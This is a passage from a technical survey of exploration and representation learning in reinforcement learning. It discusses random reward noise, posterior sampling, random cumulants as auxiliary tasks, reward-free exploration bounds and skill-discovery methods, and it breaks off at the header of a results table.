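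The benefit may not come entirely from exploration. A value function that takes z as an input has to predict future random rewards for many different goals, and this can improve the network's internal features even when the agent never pursues the rewards. Hiding z removes most of this extra training along with the goals. RLE's large gains in games where rewards are easy to find would fit either explanation.

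The exact form of the random function seems to matter little. On a selection of Atari games, RLE beat PPO whether z came from a sphere, a cube or a normal distribution, and with 2, 8, 32 or 128 components. On the robots, a smaller feature network worked about as well.

Outside the grid, φ isn't completely random. On Atari and in Isaac Gym, each update moves most of its weights 0.5% of the way towards those of the value network, which trains partly on the task reward, so RLE's goals carry a little task information. On Atari, this information accounts for only a small part of RLE's gain. With a fully random φ, the interquartile mean was about the same, and RLE's chance of beating PPO was slightly lower.

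### When plain noise helps

If white noise did so badly in Isaac Gym, it is odd that Random Reward Perturbation (RRP), the method of Ma and colleagues, gains so much from it. At every step, RRP adds a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero to the task reward. The standard deviation starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to zero, by default over the first 30% of training:

σ(t) = max{0, 1 − t/(0.3T)},

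where T is the length of training. A tenth of the way through, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.67.

The tests used nine tasks: three with simulated walking or standing robots, three with a robot arm that moves a block, and three with a robot hand that turns a block, an egg or a pen. Each task had a sparse version, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a dense version that also rewarded progress. RRP improved the final average of both SAC and PPO in all 18 versions.

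The gains were far larger with sparse rewards. On the sparse pushing task, for example, SAC rose from 0 to 75.64 and PPO from 0 to 40.33. On the dense version, SAC rose from 13.40 to 18.11 and PPO from 12.39 to 17.37. Ma and colleagues report many spreads of exactly 0.00, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gains. RRP usually learned more slowly than RND and two other methods with structured bonuses.

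A simple driving task shows how noise can help. A car in a valley must reach the peak on its right, where it earns +1, but it receives a small penalty every time it uses the engine. SAC soon learned to apply no force, which avoids the penalty but means the car never reaches the peak. With noisy rewards, SAC kept trying other behaviour, covered more of the valley and found the peak.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that noise produces more varied trajectories, but it wrongly assumes that a policy with more varied outputs must lead to more varied states. In an environment where every action has the same result, extra variety in the actions would change nothing. In the twenty-step lock, it would mostly send the agent back to the start.

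The two sets of experiments do not strictly conflict, because the Isaac Gym test compared white noise with RLE, while Ma and colleagues compared it with no noise. White noise could well be better than nothing and worse than a random goal. The noise also differed. The Isaac Gym version had a constant weight of 0.01, whereas RRP's starts as large as the reward for success and then disappears. The two teams also used different tasks, and Ma and colleagues did not include RLE among their baselines. Their results do contradict the general claim that random noise in the reward can't help exploration.

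RRP's noise can also last longer than its definition suggests. The PPO version uses each draw for one batch of experience and then discards it. SAC learns from a store of up to a million past steps, and RRP saves the noise alongside each step. Every replay of a step therefore includes the same random bonus or penalty, scaled down as training goes on. This could push the value estimate up or down for a long time in a region with only one stored step, but across 100 similar steps the average of the draws is typically a tenth as large.

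The noise would then have the most influence where the agent has the least experience, which is useful for exploration. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and it must be incomplete because RRP also helped PPO.

### Randomness that shrinks with evidence

Posterior sampling, an older family of methods, has this property by design. The agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. Before each episode, it updates the distribution using everything it has seen, draws one environment from it, and works out the best policy for that environment. It then follows that policy until the episode ends. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved one of the first guarantees for a method of this kind, a limit on regret, which is the reward the agent loses by not following the best policy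 from the start.

Their argument begins with the fact that, given the same data, the true environment M* and the sampled environment M have the same distribution. The best attainable value is therefore the same in both on average. If π is the policy that is best for M, the expected regret in an episode is

E[V(π in M) − V(π in M*)].

This is how much more reward the agent's next policy would earn in the sampled environment than in the real one. If the difference isn't large, the agent loses little reward. If it is, the agent soon visits the states where the sample was wrong, and the new data make that mistake less likely.

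Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the plain version of posterior sampling is as good as any other method in the worst case, which theorists had long been unable to show. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, total regret grows at most in proportion to √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters mainly when there are few episodes. No method can improve on that rate for every prior. At this rate, four times as many episodes double the total regret, so the average regret per episode halves. The result averages regret over the agent's prior and assumes that the agent can sample and plan exactly.

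Posterior sampling needs a finite environment small enough to model and plan in, as Amin and colleagues note. Randomised value functions don't need a model. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes the idea as randomly sampling value functions instead of actions. Before each episode, the program adds a separate normal random number to every stored reward and fits a value function to the altered data. The agent then takes the action with the highest value under that function throughout the episode.

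In ordinary linear regression, adding noise of the right size to the data and then fitting it gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. In reinforcement learning the sample is only approximate, but it keeps the main feature, which is that the average noise over n tries of an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the count bonus does. Actions the agent has rarely tried will therefore sometimes look much better than they are, and the agent will try them.

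The method also depends on how long each random draw lasts. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a distant action that the agent has tried only once. Value estimates spread backwards from the distant state one step at a time. If the program keeps the same noise throughout, a high draw raises the value of the entire route and gives the agent a reason to set out. If it draws new noise for each calculation, high and low draws partly cancel before they reach the start. RLE's goals differ from white noise in much the same way.

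The main example is a grid of N × N squares, where the agent moves down one row per step and either left or right. A chest in the bottom-right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each step to the right along the diagonal reduces the reward by 0.01/N, and the agent has to learn which button moves it right in each square. Agents that explore by random actions need on the order of 2^N episodes. In about half of its episodes, an agent that samples from its beliefs acts as if the chest holds treasure, so it goes as far right as it has learned to and then tries something new. It learns the best policy within 2N episodes on average, which for N = 50 is 100 episodes instead of about a quadrillion.

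These methods use task information. Once the agent has opened the chest, its contents are the same in every later sample, and a different task reward would have led to different samples. Before the agent has seen any rewards, its sampled goals depend only on the prior and are much like RLE's.

### Late in training

RRP's reward noise is gone after the first 30% of training, even from the experience SAC has stored, and the agent then trains on the task reward alone. This happens whether or not the agent has found the goal. An agent that hasn't found it is then in the same position as one trained without RRP, except for whatever it learned while the noise was present.

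In posterior sampling and randomised value functions, the randomness for each part of the environment shrinks as the agent gathers data about that part, so it stays high in rarely visited parts however long training lasts. An agent that has found a good policy may therefore still occasionally head for a poorly known region, but only while the data leave a real chance that the region is better.

RLE keeps the distribution of z and the weight on the random reward constant throughout training, so the agent always trains on a mixture of the task and an arbitrary goal. Mahankali and colleagues expect a trained policy to concentrate on the task reward, because only that part stays the same when z changes. They believe the random part then acts as a mild regulariser that keeps the policy from becoming too rigid. They did not measure this directly, but it fits one result on a pole-balancing task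 in Isaac Gym, where PPO's performance collapsed halfway through training while RLE's stayed high.

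## Predicting random signals to learn useful features

An RLE agent tries to collect its random rewards. An agent can also learn to predict a random signal without pursuing it. This agent still acts only to earn the task reward, so any benefit has to come through the features its network learns.

The lower layers of such a network turn each observation into a list of numbers, the features φ(s). A final layer multiplies them by weights w to give the value estimate φ(s)·w. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction made from the same features, using separate weights. When the prediction is wrong, training adjusts both those weights and the shared features.

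Many auxiliary tasks are general value functions. A general value function is like an ordinary value function, but it replaces the task reward with any signal the designer picks, called a cumulant. Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced auxiliary tasks of this kind in 2011 with the Horde system. Later designers mostly hand-picked signals, such as how much each part of the screen changes. Random cumulants usually come from a neural network whose random weights stay fixed.

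### Value is linear in reward

For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = r + γPV, which rearranges to

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. As Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write out, cumulants obey the same formula. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward. If one reward function is a weighted sum of others, its value function is therefore the same weighted sum of theirs.

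Take three states in a row, A → B → C, where C leads only back to itself and γ = 0.5. The value of C is twice its reward, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The value of B is its own reward plus half the value of C, and the value of A is its own reward plus half the value of B. Three arbitrary cumulants then have these values:

| Cumulant in A, B, C | Value in A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 1, −1, 2 | 1.5, 1, 4 |
| 2, 1, −1 | 2, 0, −2 |
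| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |

With weights of 1/4, −1/8 and 3/8 on the rows, the cumulants sum to (0, 0, 1), the reward function of a task that gives a reward of 1 in state C. With the same weights, the values sum to (0.5, 1, 2), the correct value function for that task. An agent that had already learned the three predictions would only need to find three weights when it discovered the task reward.

The match in this example is exact because three independent cumulants can be combined to give any reward over three states. With only the first two, no weights would give (0, 0, 1). An Atari game has far more states than a network has outputs, so the match there can only be approximate.

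A different problem is that the agent's predictions become outdated when its policy changes. Suppose the agent starts staying in A forever. It never reaches C, so the true value of A is now 0. The three cumulants' values at A become 2, 4 and 0, and the same weights still give the right answer, 2/4 − 4/8 + 0 = 0. But an agent using its old predictions would still estimate 0.5. The weights work because they describe the reward, which hasn't changed. The predictions depend on P, which changes with the policy, so an agent that keeps improving its policy must keep relearning its predictions.

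### How features collapse

Most value-based agents learn by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for a state towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. If the agent has never seen a reward, the correct value is zero everywhere. Lyle and Rowland (2021) point out in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* that the network can predict zero by shrinking its output weights towards zero. Each update to the features is proportional to those weights, so the features then stop changing.

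Having the network predict the task's value many times over, with different output weights, doesn't solve the problem. In the limit of very many such predictions, with the output weights held fixed, Lyle and Rowland show that each feature f changes according to

df/dt = −(I − γP)f,

and shrinks to zero. In the three-state example, a feature's value at C shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2), but the difference between its values at B and C shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). At t = 10, about 0.7% of the first remains and less than 0.005% of the second. The feature stops distinguishing the states well before it vanishes. If a reward finally turns up, the network has little left with which to tell the rewarding state from the others.

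Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, describes a related problem, "capacity loss", in which networks become less able to fit new targets as reinforcement learning goes on.

Random cumulants prevent the collapse in this model because their values aren't zero. The features settle at (I − γP)⁻¹z instead, where z is a random reward for each state. In the three-state example, a feature might settle at (1.5, 1, 4), which distinguishes all three states.

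### What random cumulants add

The matrix that multiplies the vector z contains information about the environment, although z itself contains none. The matrix amplifies some patterns much more than others. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, while a reward that alternates between 1 and −1 adds up to about 0.5. Patterns that persist as the agent moves therefore dominate the features, so states that lead to one another tend to have similar features.

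The dominant patterns are the leading left singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹. Lyle and Rowland prove that these features give the smallest expected error in the value function if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. So the useful information comes from the dynamics under the current policy.

Their proof assumes infinitely many predictions and fixed output weights. It also lets each state's features change independently, which leaves out any effect of the network's architecture. Le Lan and colleagues let the features and weights change together, and found that the features may never settle. In a loop of three states, a pair of features rotates indefinitely. The rotation is harmless because the features are equally good for learning the main value function at every stage.

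Lyle and Rowland tested the theoretical features on a chain of 30 states with a reward at each end. They computed the features for one policy and measured how well those features could represent the value functions of other policies that came up during training. The features generally did better than random ones, but the fit got worse as the other policies became less similar to the original.

For their Atari tests, they added random cumulants to Double DQN, a standard value-based agent. Each cumulant was 100 times the change in a random network's output from one step to the next. Most of these changes cancel when added up, so the agent was roughly predicting the difference between the output's future average and its current level. The theory assumes that all the predictions share one fixed policy, but the agent estimated the highest value it could achieve for each cumulant separately.

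The random cumulants generally helped in games with sparse rewards, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. They also helped in a version of Pong that hid the penalty for losing a point, so the agent could learn only from points it won. To the researchers' surprise, performance improved in games with frequent rewards too, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. The emulator randomly repeated actions in the RND experiments but not in these tests, so the two sets of Montezuma's Revenge scores aren't comparable.

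Lyle and Rowland also hid the small, common rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert, and none of their agents learned to play these versions well. In Ms. Pac-Man this meant hiding the reward for small pellets, which the player must eat to finish a level. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against random cumulants, but it suggests that better features can't make up for a missing incentive.

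### Thousands of random questions

*Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah et al., 2021) made the predictions more varied by including the agent's possible actions. On Atari, the program divides the screen into 16 patches, computes the same random weighted sum of the pixels in each, and measures how much each sum changes between steps. The network predicts the discounted sum of each patch's changes under the current policy.

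It also makes more complicated predictions, such as the sum of how much one patch will change if the agent moves left and how much another will change if it then fires. The program builds these predictions in eight layers. Each new prediction specifies an action and adds the change in a randomly chosen patch to a randomly chosen prediction from the layer below. In a game with 18 actions, this makes 2,320 predictions in total.

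A small experiment shows why the actions help. An agent moves at random around a room of 7 × 7 squares with a reward in the top row, and the cumulant is 1 whenever a wall blocks its move. The discounted sum of this cumulant is the same for squares that mirror each other, so a network trained to predict it can give them the same features, even if one is much closer to the reward. Predicting the cumulant for every possible sequence of three actions gave features good enough to learn the true values.

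Zheng and colleagues sample questions at random because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Sampled questions about 64 random features eventually did as well as a full set of four-step questions about the hand-picked wall signal.

A stop-gradient experiment tested the features most directly. Training the policy and the task-value estimate changed only the upper layers of the network, while the lower layers learned only from predicting the random signals. On 49 Atari games, this agent outperformed an ordinary agent that used the same algorithm, A2C, but trained all its layers on the task reward. On 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments, it matched the ordinary agent's final performance.

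The agent had no exploration bonus and no random goals, so this result is strong evidence that random predictions can produce useful features. The features still depended partly on the task, though. The task reward trained the policy, which determined what the agent saw, and many of the predictions were about what would happen under that policy.

Zheng and colleagues also compared three auxiliary tasks that researchers had designed by hand:

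- Multi-horizon value prediction estimates the task's value under ten different discount factors.
- Pixel control predicts how much the agent could change each part of the screen.
- CURL trains the network to recognise different versions of the same recent frames.

When both the task reward and the auxiliary predictions trained the features, the random questions matched or beat all three hand-designed tasks on Atari. They also clearly beat the other two in DeepMind Lab, where the team didn't test CURL. In the stop-gradient setting, none of the hand-designed tasks beat ordinary A2C on Atari. CURL had helped agents with very little experience in earlier work, but it reduced performance in these longer runs.

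The elaborate action-based questions may account for only part of this success. On six Atari games, Zheng and colleagues compared them with many plain discounted sums, each for a different random feature. The action-based questions did much better in one game, slightly better in two, about the same in two, and worse in one. Predicting only one step ahead did worst in all six.

### How many predictions a network can use

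The theory's infinite limit suggests that more random predictions should give better features. But real networks have a limited number of features to share among the predictions. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) notes that adding prediction tasks then forces a trade-off between their errors.

In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) measured how this approach scales with the size of the network and the number of tasks. Each of their cumulants is 1 when a random network's output is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, with the threshold set so that the cumulant is 1 in a chosen share of states. The main network trains on recorded Atari play, without the recorded game rewards, and predicts the discounted sum of each cumulant for an agent that acts completely at random. Because this policy is fixed, the targets don't shift as the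 real agent improves.

After this phase, the researchers froze the features and trained only a linear layer on the game's reward. On five games, a network of twice the standard width did best with 10 predictions, while one of eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. The wider network has tens of millions of parameters, so it is surprising that more predictions didn't help. Farebrother and colleagues say it is unclear why additional predictions make the results worse.

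Across 46 games, proto-value networks with the widest network and 100 predictions outperformed features trained on the earlier kind of random cumulant, features trained to predict their own future values, and features trained to imitate the recorded actions. In many games they scored comparably to DQN, the original deep value-based Atari agent, although the linear layer trained for only 3.75 million steps and DQN for 50 million. The 3.75 million steps exclude the recorded experience, which provided screens the new agent would otherwise have had to find itself.

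The type of random signal mattered a lot. Farebrother and colleagues replaced the random convolutional networks with hash functions, which assign 0 or 1 to each image arbitrarily, so changing a single pixel can change the output. The resulting features were better than those of an untrained network but did poorly compared with those from the original method. The random networks probably did better because, like RE3's encoder, they tend to give similar images similar outputs. If so, the useful information came partly from the architecture that generated the cumulants and partly from what the network learned about the dynamics.

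### Using the predictions on a new task

The three-state example suggests using random predictions more directly, by combining them into the value function of a new task. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a method named RaMP, which has a similar aim to zero-shot methods.

RaMP starts with recorded experience that needs no reward labels. It uses random networks to assign several numbers to each state and action, and treats each number as a reward. It then trains other networks to predict the discounted sum of each random reward over the next H steps, given the current state and the agent's next H actions.

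For a new task, the agent collects some examples of the task's reward and uses linear regression to express them as a weighted sum of the random rewards. It then applies the same weights to the predicted sums to estimate the return from any sequence of actions. At every step, the agent generates many random sequences and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest estimated return.

Because the predictions depend on a sequence of actions, they avoid the problem caused by the agent's change of policy in the three-state example. In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the actions determine everything that happens, so the predictions stay correct whatever policy the agent adopts. Planning with them is less reliable when chance is involved, because an agent that commits to a sequence can't react to events partway through. The formal argument for RaMP's planning covers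 only deterministic environments. The number of random features needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many features. Some error will remain if the random networks can't express the new reward well.

Chen and colleagues tested RaMP on four simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or turning on a tap, each with 25 goals that the methods had not trained on. RaMP adapted faster than two methods that learn a step-by-step model of the environment. It also beat two methods that, unlike RaMP, had reward labels for 25 other goals. On a simulated one-legged robot that had to reach new speeds or heights, RaMP again did best.

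Part of the advantage comes from predicting the whole sum at once. A step-by-step model uses each predicted state to predict the next, so its mistakes build up. RaMP's error in estimating returns was 25.7 on the one-legged robot, compared with 50.2 for such a model, and 65.1 on a pendulum, compared with 395.4.

These tests were all in simulation and used only four random seeds per method. The recorded experience typically came from noisy policies pursuing various objectives in the same environments, so it probably already included many of the states that the new tasks required. Random features could not have supplied those states.

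### When other targets work better

Predicting task rewards seems to work better than predicting random ones when the agent receives rewards often. Dabney and colleagues argue that an agent's features need to represent the series of value functions it will go through as its policy improves. They therefore had the network predict the task returns of the agent's recent policies. On 57 Atari games, an agent trained this way achieved about twice the mean and median score of Double DQN.

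Random cumulants did worse overall than the other auxiliary tasks in the same study, but they did best in some of the games where exploration is hardest. We would expect this if sparse rewards cause features to collapse. An agent that has seen almost no reward gains little from predicting the returns of its past policies, because those returns are nearly all zero.

Dabney and colleagues also saved each network at regular intervals and tested how well its features could represent later value functions. Methods with smaller errors on this test generally scored higher in the games. Their ranking is harder to reconcile with the results of Zheng and colleagues, where random questions outperformed multi-horizon value prediction, which also uses the task reward. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and multi-horizon prediction covers only the current policy, so neither result settles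 whether reward-based targets are better in general.

Targets designed without the task reward can also work better than random ones. Le Lan and colleagues compared four kinds of cumulant in a small four-room grid and in a task where a car must get up a hill. They took one kind directly from the leading patterns of (I − γP)⁻¹ and made another by using features learned from experience to group states. Both led to faster learning than normally distributed random cumulants or the thresholded kind used in proto-value networks. All four were better than no pre-training.

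The exact method needs the full matrix P, which is impractical to obtain for an environment like an Atari game. Random cumulants avoid this but can require many predictions. For a simplified form of training, Le Lan and colleagues show that getting within ε of the ideal features takes on the order of 1/ε² more cumulants than features. The bound is tighter when a few patterns in the dynamics are much stronger than the rest, so random cumulants should work best in such environments.

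Wayfarer, the 2026 Atari agent, bases its skills on slowly changing features, which are similar to the persistent patterns that predicting random cumulants tends to produce. The test without those skills removed them without replacing them, so it doesn't show how well random features would have done.

Random targets are also likely to do badly when observations contain much irrelevant detail. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must track traffic lights and pedestrians but not the colour of buildings or the type of trees. Nothing makes a random network respond more strongly to a traffic light than to a tree, so an agent learning to predict its output could use up features on scenery. Targets based on the task reward should do clearly better in such settings. Atari screens contain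 relatively little irrelevant detail, so good results on them are weak evidence that random predictions would work as well on a real road.

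## Exploring and practising before any reward is known

RaMP could estimate the return of a new task only because its recorded experience already covered the states the task required. An obvious way to collect such experience without a task is to let the agent explore by itself. The questions are then how much exploration is enough to prepare for an unknown reward, and what the agent should keep from it, such as data, skills, a policy or a model of the environment.

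### Enough data for every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formulated the question about data as a mathematical problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, perhaps one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a good policy from its records without acting again. The same records must work for any number of reward functions.

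Jin and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do this, with high probability, after a number of episodes of order

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε,

apart from logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The expected return of every computed policy must be within about ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, the first term becomes the larger one, and it is the one people usually quote. Halving ε then takes four times as many episodes, and so does doubling the number of states.

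For every combination of state and time step, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for anything else. It then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to train policies to get there, saving them during training. Next, the agent plays many more episodes, each with a saved policy picked at random, and acts randomly once it reaches that policy's target step. The algorithm builds a model of the dynamics from how often each action led to each next state. When it is given a reward function, it uses this model to plan.

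Covering the states is enough because the reward has no effect on the dynamics. A model that accurately predicts where each policy goes can also predict each policy's return under any reward. Some states are too hard to reach for the agent to learn much about them, but for the same reason they hardly matter. The proof ignores a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with a probability of at least ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such combinations, and each visit affects at most H of reward, so together they can change the expected return by no more than

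SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

The guarantee is very loose for simple environments. For the twenty-step lock, with 20 steps per episode and ε = 0.5, the first term alone comes to about ten billion episodes, whereas the record-keeping agent needed at most 230 actions. One try is enough to learn what an action does in the lock, but the theorem also has to cover environments where an action can lead to any state with some probability, and estimating those probabilities takes many tries. The second term is even larger than the first unless ε is below about 1/(S²H²), or 1/160,000 for the lock.

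### What generality costs

The number of episodes an agent needs grows in proportion to S², where S is the number of states, if it explores before the reward is known, and in proportion to S if it knows the reward in advance. With 100 states, not knowing the reward means roughly 100 times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this extra factor of S if it has to work for every reward. When the reward is known, the agent only needs to estimate the average value of the states an action leads to, which is a single number. When it is unknown, any of those states could turn out to have any value, so the agent has to learn the probability of reaching each one.

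*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reduced the dependence on H and dropped the separate practice for each state. Its algorithm keeps an upper limit on how wrong its value estimates could be under any policy and any reward, and sends the agent wherever this limit is largest. An action's contribution to the limit shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries, like the count bonus. The result therefore formally justifies this kind of bonus even when the task is given only after exploration ends.

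Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also considered an easier problem, in which there is a limited list of possible rewards. The list is fixed before exploration starts, but the agent can't see it until afterwards. These are the leading terms when the dynamics may differ from step to step:

| Rewards the agent must prepare for | Result | Order of episodes |
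|---|---|---|
| Any | Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² |
| Any | Kaufmann and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| Any | Li and colleagues | H³S²A/ε² |
| A limited list, hidden during exploration | Li and colleagues | H³SA/ε² |
| One, known in advance | Best possible | H³SA/ε² |

The last two rows are the same, so exploring without seeing the reward takes almost no extra data as long as the number of possible rewards is at most polynomial in S, A and H. The extra factor of S is needed for a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward, including one that an adversary designs after looking at the data.

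However, the theorem's conditions imply that this holds only when ε is below about 1/(H⁴S³A³), which is about one ten-billionth for the lock. At any accuracy an engineer would realistically ask for, the guarantee requires more exploration. All of these results also assume a finite set of states that the agent can count, which rules out most tasks with camera images.

### Learning distinguishable skills

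Other methods keep behaviour instead of data. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill label z, such as a number from 1 to 10, and gives it to the policy as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the label was z. The agent's reward is

log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With ten equally likely labels, the reward is 0 when the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, which is no better than guessing. It is about 2.2 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 at certainty. The agent therefore learns to visit different states for different labels.

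The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the state, which measures how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the label. The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", 2018).

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked what such skills are good for. They describe a policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The policy's return is then proportional to the average of the states' rewards, weighted by these shares. The achievable sets of shares form a solid with flat sides, and for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of its corners is optimal.

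Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But with S states and A actions, there can be up to A^S corners and, under a regularity condition, at most S distinct skills. With 20 states and two actions, that means at most 20 skills for as many as 1,048,576 corners. Adding more skill labels only produces duplicates, so an agent that just picks its best skill will do worse than it could on many tasks.

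Eysenbach and colleagues note that policies trained to reach individual states don't cover all the optimal policies either. Jin and colleagues' algorithm trains such policies but avoids the problem because it uses them only to collect data, then plans a new policy for each reward.

### The best place to start, in one model

The second result is more favourable to skills. Suppose that the agent starts with a distribution ρ over states, an adversary picks the reward, and the agent changes its distribution to ρ*. Its total cost is

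regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

After a policy adapts to a reward, its regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible, and the KL divergence measures how much its state distribution has changed. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the worst-case sum of the two is lowest when the policy starts from the average state distribution of the skills.

For example, suppose an agent can spend all its time in any one of three states. The skills are to stay in each of them, and their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Adapting from this average to staying in a single state requires a change of log 3, or about 1.1, measured by KL divergence, whichever state has the reward. Starting from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would reduce the change to 0.22 for the first state but increase it to 2.3 for the other two. So the training objective pushes the skills apart and also keeps their average equally far from each of them.

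This result depends heavily on how the model penalises change. The KL divergence ignores distance, so the penalty for moving to the neighbouring square can be as large as for moving to the far end of a maze. The model also adds no penalty for finding the reward or working out which actions produce the new distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues call it "somewhat unrealistic" and point out that real algorithms have to search over policy parameters.

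The optimal start is also a mixture, in which the agent picks a skill at random and runs it. In practice, researchers often pick one skill and fine-tune it. In the three-state example, a single skill gives the other two states zero probability, so the penalty for switching to either is infinite. The theorem therefore does not support starting from a single skill.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DIAYN learned ten clearly different routes in a two-dimensional maze within 250,000 steps, but none reached the right-hand side. This is understandable, since a skill that the discriminator already recognises with 90% confidence can gain only another 0.1 in reward per step.

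On simulated robots, the methods had two million steps of practice without a task reward, followed by 100,000 steps with one. All of them were built on the algorithm DDPG. DIAYN scored lower than plain DDPG on all eight tasks with a two-legged walker or a robot arm, such as walking, where it averaged 450 against 748. It scored higher on all four tasks with a four-legged robot, such as standing, where it averaged 718 against 392. ICM, a curiosity method that rewards prediction errors, scored lower than DDPG on ten of the twelve tasks.

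Xiao and colleagues' own method, SD3, rewards each skill for visiting states that the other skills rarely visit, and adds a novelty bonus for states new to that skill. It beat plain DDPG on all twelve tasks. Without the bonus, its skills were still easy to distinguish but didn't fully explore the maze. This suggests that DIAYN's main weakness is poor state coverage, which is consistent with the maze results.

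### One policy for many rewards

Zero-shot methods try to avoid fine-tuning. They train one policy that takes a description of the reward as an extra input, and researchers sometimes call the result a behavioural foundation model. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) describes a popular version that uses a fixed list of d features, φ(s), and describes a reward by a vector z of d weights. During pretraining, the program repeatedly draws a random z and trains the policy to maximise φ(s)·z.

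RLE trains its policy on the same kind of random reward, but only to vary the agent's behaviour while it learns a task. Zero-shot methods use the random rewards to prepare the policy for a task that is not yet known. Once the task is known, the user supplies a set of states labelled with their rewards. As in RaMP, linear regression finds the weights that best fit these labels, and the agent runs the policy with those weights as z.

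A short vector cannot describe every reward. Bagot and colleagues used a grid of 81 squares with nine features, and in one version each feature marks a group of neighbouring squares. Suppose a group contains nine squares and only one has a reward of 1. If the user labels all nine, the regression gives the group a weight of 1/9, so every square appears to be worth 1/9. The policy will take the agent to the group but won't guide it to the right square. More labels won't help, because φ is the same for all nine squares.

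Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding is approximate, but their experiments don't measure how much the approximation reduces performance, because every test reward was an exact weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise.

Their experiments address a different problem, in which nobody can supply labelled states and the agent has to find the rewards by acting. At each step, their algorithm picks the z whose policy has the highest sum of estimated return and an uncertainty bonus. The bonus uses the same kind of running matrix as Radji and Maillard's method. With grouped squares, this matrix counts the visits to each group.

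In ten random tasks with noisy rewards, the agent followed the best policy after roughly 100 to 150 steps. In a separate test without rewards, it reduced uncertainty about its features at least as fast as an explorer that visited every square. The agent didn't visit every square, because visiting one square counts for its whole group. The encoding therefore limits both the rewards the agent can represent and where it looks for them.

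### Practising on self-imposed goals

Random rewards can be far too easy to earn or beyond the agent's ability. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) presents ULEE, which chooses practice goals of intermediate difficulty. It trains a policy whose memory lasts for several episodes, so the agent can use the early episodes to find out what works. ULEE measures a goal's difficulty as the agent's failure rate in the last of these episodes, after it has had time to adapt.

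A separate search policy explores each environment and earns more reward for reaching states that would serve as harder goals. A third network predicts the difficulty of each candidate goal, so the goal doesn't have to be tested. The program then picks at random among goals with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%. The main policy is given no description of its goal and has to discover it from the rewards, as it will with a new task.

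The tests used grid worlds with four or six rooms, where the agent sees only a 5 × 5 area around it. Some tasks require it to trigger other events first, for example by bringing certain objects together. Within 20 episodes, ULEE's agent reached more than twice as many of the test goals as an agent acting at random or one pretrained with DIAYN. Its average return increased up to threefold over 30 episodes.

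The tasks were still hard for the agent. In two of the three sets, it earned no return on 60% of the tasks. ULEE also gave longer training a better start, and its lead over training from scratch lasted for the full billion steps of the test. In some cases DIAYN also had a small lead at first, but it soon disappeared.

The way ULEE describes goals has a large effect. In the default version, a goal is a count of each kind of object on the grid, so the agent has to change what is there. In another version, a goal is the agent's position together with the exact layout of the grid. Pappalardo tested both on older grid tasks with different room layouts, averaging over four random seeds:

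| Task | Random | DIAYN, exact layouts | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
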